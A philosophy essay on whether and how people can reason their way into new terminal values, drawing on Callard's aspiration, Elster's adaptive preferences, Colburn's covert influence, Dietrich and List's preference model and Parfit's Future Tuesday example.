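Sometimes a person has an inkling that something is worth caring about, but can't yet care about it properly. For example, a student who finds classical music rather dull might take a course in it because she suspects there is something in the music that she can't hear yet, and she wants to learn to hear it. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, calls her reason *proleptic*, meaning that she is acting on a value she knows she doesn't fully grasp. By contrast, a student who takes the course only for a good grade already understands what she hopes to gain.

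Callard calls this process aspiration. It usually begins with something the student can respond to now, such as one slow movement that held her attention, or admiration for her teacher. She goes to concerts and does the listening exercises. When her mind wanders during a symphony, she concludes that she has more to learn, whereas somebody trying a new flavour of ice cream would just conclude that he didn't like it. Each time she hears a little more, she gets a clearer idea of what she was trying to learn.

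Callard adapts an account from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, on which the student fully values music only if she believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards these responses as justified. The belief alone isn't enough. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but says that people who know her would be mystified if she travelled to Germany to hear it. The trip would make sense for her mother, who values opera.

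Her own attempt to become a classicist shows how much work this can involve. As a college senior, she would have said only something vague about a fulfilling life if asked what she hoped to get from studying Greek and Latin. She then translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see what was good about it only gradually. When she gave up vegetarianism, however, she could see in advance what she would gain, because she already valued hospitality. She calls this second kind of change self-cultivation.

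Aspiration faces a dilemma that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's new love of music follows from values she already has, she has only worked out what those values implied and hasn't acquired a new one. If it doesn't follow from them, it seems to be something that happened to her rather than something she did. Callard's solution is that the student takes her standard from the person she is trying to become, rather than deriving her future values from her present ones. She looks up to that person and judges her present efforts by how close they bring her to hearing music as that person does.

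The student's present desires and ideas cause what she does, so the future isn't causing the past. Her later self only provides the standard by which her efforts succeed or fail. She can't treat that standard as a utility function to maximise, because she doesn't yet know how someone who loved music would rank a quartet against a symphony, or an evening of either against one with friends. If she knew this from the inside, she would already have what she took the course to get.

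Aspiration also makes choosing a transformative experience look less blind. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason explains that people who become parents usually imagine it beforehand, try to learn about it and spend time with other people's children. Deciding to go ahead is one step in a longer change. Their preparation may not tell them what being a parent is like, but it gives them some chance to correct their idea of it along the way.

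Bernard Williams held that all of a person's reasons must connect with motives she already has. His followers would say that the student already wanted to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating. Callard denies that learning to value music can consist in satisfying values one already has. The student may well have had this general desire to appreciate worthwhile things, but it would have applied equally to wine or chess, and it couldn't have helped her tell whether she was hearing the symphony better than she had the week before.

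The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Callard's aspirants don't desire what they pursue and only respect it intellectually. That fairly describes some of her examples, and many people do come to love music more simply, by enjoying a little and wanting more. But enjoyment doesn't explain why someone would persist through months of hardly enjoying it.

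Using a later self as the standard is riskier than the music example suggests. A young man who admires professional gamblers might set out to see the world as they do, practise as hard as the music student, and decide at the end that it all made sense. Callard excludes such cases by assuming that every change she discusses is for the better.

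## What separates a reasoned revision from a mere change

The music student and the young man who imitates gamblers both worked hard to acquire their new values, and both end up comfortable with them. Most people would say that she learned something and he went astray. Anyone who thinks people can reason about their ends needs a way to tell these cases apart, whether that reasoning involves making ends definite, fitting them together, endorsing them, looking for something to live for, or aspiring to them.

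Spohn asks what is rational about a change of preference. A change in what we want as a means is as rational as the change of belief behind it, but with things we want for their own sake, he says we enter "entirely insecure terrain". Most people who criticise such wants do so on moral grounds. They can call a change towards better desires good and the reverse bad, which makes the subject part of moral education. Spohn sets aside the question of what would make such desires rational, and he isn't sure how to separate the rational from the moral.

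Moral improvement alone can't distinguish a reasoned revision from a mere change. A bully who becomes gentle after a stroke is a better man, but he didn't reason his way there. A woman who gives up stamp collecting for chess, after thinking about what she gets from each, may have reasoned well without becoming morally better or worse.

### Wants that shrink to fit

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, calls this adaptive preference formation and uses it to criticize utilitarianism. If we judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants, keeping the fox away from the grapes does no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he would never get them, so his indifference is a poor justification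 for keeping them from him.

The fox tells himself something false about the grapes, but a desire can also weaken without a false belief. Suppose a cellist damages her hand and learns that she will never perform again. Within weeks, performing no longer attracts her. Her opinion of concerts hasn't changed, but the wish to perform went away after it became painful. Another cellist with the same injury decides that she doesn't want to spend thirty years mourning a career, and sets out to care about teaching instead. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. Yet both women have lost the same goal and now want only what they can have.

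*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) examines several ways Elster tried to distinguish adaptation from the deliberate planning of one's preferences. Adaptation tends to go further than circumstances require and to devalue options that are out of reach, while planners tend to raise the value they place on options within reach, but these are only typical symptoms. Elster also contrasted a "purely causal process" with a deliberate strategy, but deliberate strategies have causes too. The problem can't be that adaptation is unconscious, because hardly anyone consciously cultivates ordinary desires, such as the desire for lunch.

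Elster also suggested that planners shape their desires to fit their higher-order preferences. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants not to have such disobedient desires. If she has this higher-order preference only because her upbringing drilled obedience into her, she doesn't become more autonomous by suppressing her dislike of washing dishes.

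Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences involve *covert* influence. An influence is covert if it explains someone's preference only as long as they don't know about it. The fox can't think "I believe these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing they are sour on that basis. But the cellist who planned her new life can fully explain why she loves teaching, including the role of her injury, and still love it.

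Colburn offers this as a condition of autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. He doesn't present it as a theory of rational preference, but we can also use it to check whether someone's own reasons explain a change or only make it look reasoned.

### Three tests

One natural test, *acceptance*, is whether the person's earlier self would have accepted the reasoning, even if she would not have welcomed the result. At thirty, a lawyer might have dreaded losing her ambition and still found no fault in the argument that later ended it. An agent that judges everything by its current utility function makes no use of this distinction when it decides whether to listen to an argument. It evaluates hearing the argument as it would evaluate taking a pill that might change its goals, by how well the actions it expects to take afterwards would serve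 its current goals.

Requiring the earlier self's acceptance rules out the blow to the head, which involved no reasoning to accept. But it also gives her a veto that she may not deserve. Suppose a man grew up despising the people across the river and wanted his town to keep them out. After working beside them for three years, he no longer wants this. His earlier self would have rejected everything that persuaded him, but that only shows how prejudiced he was. The music student would also fail the test, because at the start she couldn't hear what later convinced her. A gullible person, however, would pass it after almost any change.

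We could instead test for *endorsement*, meaning that the later self, on reflection, judges the new end to be worth having. Colburn's account of autonomy includes a version of this test. He requires only that people would make this judgement if they reflected, so a talented pianist who became a cancer researcher without ever weighing the two careers can still pass. But a thorough manipulator will produce the endorsement as well as the end. Someone brainwashed by a cult may joyfully and sincerely say that they have discovered the truth.

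The remaining test is *dependence on reasons*. A person passes if she changed because of something that bears on whether the end is worth having, and would otherwise have kept her old end. Other causes can still play a part. The lawyer may have started thinking about her life only because a broken leg kept her at home, but she passes if she would have kept her ambition had she found better reasons for it.

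A change of ends also isn't reasoned merely because good reasons for the new end exist. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. Ice cream may well be worth wanting, and the audience will say so, but the hidden frames produced the desire.

| Change | Acceptance | Endorsement | Dependence on reasons |
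|---|---|---|---|
| The vegetarian decides to eat the stew | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The student learns to love music | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The cinema audience comes to want ice cream | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The recruit comes to love the cult | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The cinema audience passes the acceptance test because, before the film, they would have agreed with everything they now say in favour of ice cream. Crisp adds that the explanation for their desire changes if someone tells them about the trick. If a customer then still wants ice cream because the night is hot, the heat now explains her desire. Similarly, a person can acquire a terminal goal by accident or through someone else's scheming and later come to hold it for reasons of her own.

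The test of dependence on reasons fits most people's judgements about these four cases better than the other tests do. But to apply it, we must already know which considerations are reasons for having an end, and the young gambler thinks he has many reasons for his.

### Which features of an option move someone

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a more exact account of how reasons produce preferences. As in *A model of non-informational preference change*, only some features of the options move a person at a given time, but here each option simply has or lacks a given property. The set of properties that move her is her *motivational state*, M. She also has a *weighing relation*, which is a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. To compare two options, she ignores every property outside M and checks which of the remaining bundles ranks higher:

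x ≽ y in state M exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Here ≽ is her preference between options and ≥ is her weighing relation.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes. Suppose a man ranks "sweet and healthy" above "healthy", "healthy" above "sweet", and "sweet" above a bundle with neither property. He has to choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet:

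| What moves him | What counts about the sweet cake | What counts about the healthy cake | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness only | Sweet | Nothing | The sweet cake |
| Health only | Nothing | Healthy | The healthy cake |
| Both | Sweet | Healthy | The healthy cake |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

His ranking of bundles is the same in every row. If he cares only about sweetness and then has gallstones, health may become the only thing that moves him. His choice then reverses, although both cakes are just as he always knew them to be. (One could also redescribe this as learning, by dividing the options more finely.)

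Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation lies behind all of a person's preferences if and only if two conditions hold. She must be indifferent between options that share all the properties that move her. And if a further property begins to move her, this must not change her preference between two options that both lack it. (The proof also assumes that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing just the properties they have in common.)

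Dietrich and List argue that the model makes testable predictions once we add a hypothesis about the agent's possible motivational states or the situations that produce them. This answers the objection that the model could fit any behaviour because we can always suppose that something else has begun to motivate her. For example, if at most three properties can motivate her at once, she can sort her options into no more than 2³ = 8 levels of preference.

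The weighing relation ranks bundles of properties, not motivational states, so it gives the man no guidance about whether health *should* move him and can't serve as the higher standard that would make a change of goals rational. The model also represents a reasoned change and a mere change in the same way. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of voluntary blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States, which suggested that people who attend to the money may lose sight of the good they do. A donor whose motives change this way is no longer moved by one property of donating, the good it does, though she needn't have discovered any reason to ignore it.

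To assess such changes, Dietrich and List distinguish formal rationality, which concerns consistency, from substantive rationality, which also concerns content. We can add to the model a standard for how people should weigh properties and an account of which properties ought to motivate them in each situation. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Dietrich and List similarly hope that their mainly descriptive theory can help us think about how preferences ought to respond to reasons.

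These additions must come from a further view about what matters. On a self-interest theory, only what affects the lawyer herself should count, while on a utilitarian theory, everyone's welfare should. If she stops caring about prestige and starts caring about the tenants' troubles, the utilitarian will call this an improvement, but the egoist may call it a mistake.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

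Some properties seem to give no reason for wanting anything. If so, noticing more properties is not enough to improve one's ends, because people must also decide which properties matter.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pleasure or pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

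A man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays can satisfy all the vNM axioms. His utility function could subtract one point for each unit of pain, except pain on future Tuesdays. An operation with 100 units of pain next Tuesday would then score 0, and one with a single unit on Wednesday would score −1. He can rank every lottery by its expected score. His utility function changes each Tuesday, when that day's pain is no longer in the future, but the axioms allow that too.

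Parfit nevertheless calls him irrational, because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Parfit argues, against Hume's followers, that we have reasons for acting as well as for believing. A desire is open to rational criticism if its object is in no respect worth wanting, or is worth avoiding.

Parfit calls few desires irrational. He doesn't think it irrational to love cold showers or hate the squeak of chalk, and he calls wanting parsley on the moon, an example from Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim". Even someone who prefers the worse of two pains may have a reason, such as penance or a wish to toughen himself. The clearest cases of irrationality involve arbitrary lines. Another of Parfit's imaginary men gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home, but cares little about those a quarter of a mile further away.

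Sharon Street has defended the Tuesday man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses her suggestion that, if he remains indifferent when Tuesday comes, he might be detached from the pain, like a monk on hot coals, and not really suffer. The essay responds with a case in which he can't be detached. He must choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when someone will have convinced him that it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as before. This reply answers Street's suggestion but still relies on our intuition that the second choice is irrational.

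Now suppose the Tuesday man asks why Tuesdays should be different. He can't find an answer, and begins to care equally about pain on every day. By his old utility function, this change is a loss, because he will now choose a mild pain on Wednesday over agony on Tuesday. If he could have foreseen it, he would have had a reason to avoid the question. On Parfit's view, though, he has corrected a mistake, and he didn't need a higher goal to do it.

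This helps less with more familiar goals. Parfit admits that his clearest examples are imaginary. They exaggerate the common attitude of caring less about pains that are further in the future, which he calls perhaps defensible in this discussion. He was firmer in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), where he said that distance in time is no reason to postpone an ordeal if postponing it makes it worse. The lawyer's ambition doesn't draw an arbitrary line, and professional distinction is presumably worth something, but comparing herself with the Tuesday man won't help her decide how much.

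### Whether a revised goal was ever terminal

Many people would deny that the Tuesday man revised a terminal goal. They would say that if an argument could move him, he must have wanted to avoid pain on every day all along and been wrong about himself. In the LessWrong entry *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, Vladimir_Nesov and Zack_M_Davis state the general view behind this objection, which is that decision theory helps you win but doesn't specify what winning is, so rationality can't constrain what you want. They allow an exception if your wants are inconsistent, and another if what you thought you wanted "failed to reflect what you actually wanted". A later edit added the second exception.

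People do mistake means for ends. The vegetarian arguably did so when she thought she valued abstaining from meat for its own sake. It is harder to say whether every goal that someone gives up because of an argument was a mistake of this kind.

If "terminal" means "immune to argument", no example could count against the claim that argument can't change terminal goals, because any goal that someone revised in response to an argument would fail the definition. But then nobody could know what their terminal goals were, since nobody has heard every argument. Gandhi could say only that nobody had yet argued him out of his concern for other people's lives. We could still predict that agents will protect their terminal goals, but we couldn't predict which goals those are.

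If a terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, evidence can count against a claim about which goals are terminal. Suppose the lawyer's friends say that she only ever wanted to be useful, and wanted the partnership as a means to that. If they are right, then at thirty she would have preferred a useful life without the partnership to a partnership in which she was no use to anyone. If she would knowingly have chosen the useless partnership, her friends are wrong.

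They might then suggest that she really wanted fulfilment, and we could test this the same way. It would also help if they named the hidden goal before she decided and used it to predict her choice. If they always propose a new goal afterwards, their theory explains nothing about her.

A hidden desire to want whatever is worth wanting would survive all these tests. But that desire is so general that the lawyer would still have to decide what is worth wanting, and if she can decide that by reasoning, she has done what the slogan was supposed to rule out.

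Rejecting the slogan also raises a problem. If the lawyer reasoned her way out of a terminal goal, we have to explain what, other than another desire, gave her reasons their force. In his interview with Cogito, Parfit answers that there are truths about what we have reason to want, and that most good reasons for acting come from these truths. J. L. Mackie thought that objective values which prescribe what to do were too "queer" to be part of the universe. Parfit replied that our ordinary reasons for caring about things don't seem queer, and that if we reject them, we should also conclude that there are no reasons for believing anything.

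Parfit also denied that believing we have a reason must move us. He cited Christine Korsgaard's example of someone too depressed to care about anything, who could still believe she had a reason to act. This makes reasons less mysterious, but even if the lawyer concluded that the partnership wasn't worth wanting, we still need to explain why she then stopped wanting it.

If arguments can change terminal goals, someone's present utility function isn't enough to predict what they will pursue after they have thought about it. And if good arguments can change a person's terminal goals, bad but persuasive ones probably can too.

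### One starting point, several destinations

Even with good arguments, a person who reflects on his ends might reach different conclusions depending on which one he considers first. A value learner that updates by conditionalisation doesn't have this problem. If one piece of evidence triples the odds of a hypothesis and an independent piece halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times what they were, whichever comes first.

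Suppose a man works in a laboratory abroad while his father grows frail at home. He is committed to looking after his father himself, to finishing his research, and to giving anything important his full effort. He can keep any two of these commitments but not all three. Like the vegetarian, he holds on to whatever seems firmest while he tests the rest. If he begins during a visit home, his father's needs seem firmest, and he gives up the research. If he begins during a good week at the laboratory, the research seems firmest, and he hires a nurse instead of looking after his father himself.

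His new life may then strengthen whichever conclusion he reached. Dietrich and List allow that some properties may crowd others out of a person's motivational state. If he moves home, he will see every day how much his father needs him, and the research may gradually stop moving him. If he stays abroad, the opposite may happen.

Either change could pass all three tests. In both cases, his earlier self would have accepted the reasoning, his later self would endorse the result, and he would have acted on real reasons. But those reasons explain only why he gave something up. Whether he gave up the research or the care of his father depended on where he happened to be when he started thinking.

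One response is that reason sometimes permits more than one answer, as Schmidtz thought when he advised Kate to pick a career. This is plausible if the man knows that his reasons are evenly balanced. It is harder to accept if he believes that reflection has *shown* him that his father matters more, because he could have become just as sure of the opposite. He can check by reflecting again from the opposite starting point, thinking about his father while at the laboratory and about the research while at his father's bedside. If he reaches the same conclusion both times, he has some evidence that it doesn't depend on the order. If he doesn't, he should be less confident in it, even though he must still choose where to live.

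Other people can also take advantage of the order. Suppose his sister wants him to come home and invites him for a weekend just before he has to decide. She says nothing false and doesn't press him, but she expects that seeing their father will settle the matter, and it does. Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests telling him why she invited him. He might say he needed to see his father before deciding and is glad she arranged it. But if he can no longer explain his decision except as her doing, he has reason to think it through again.
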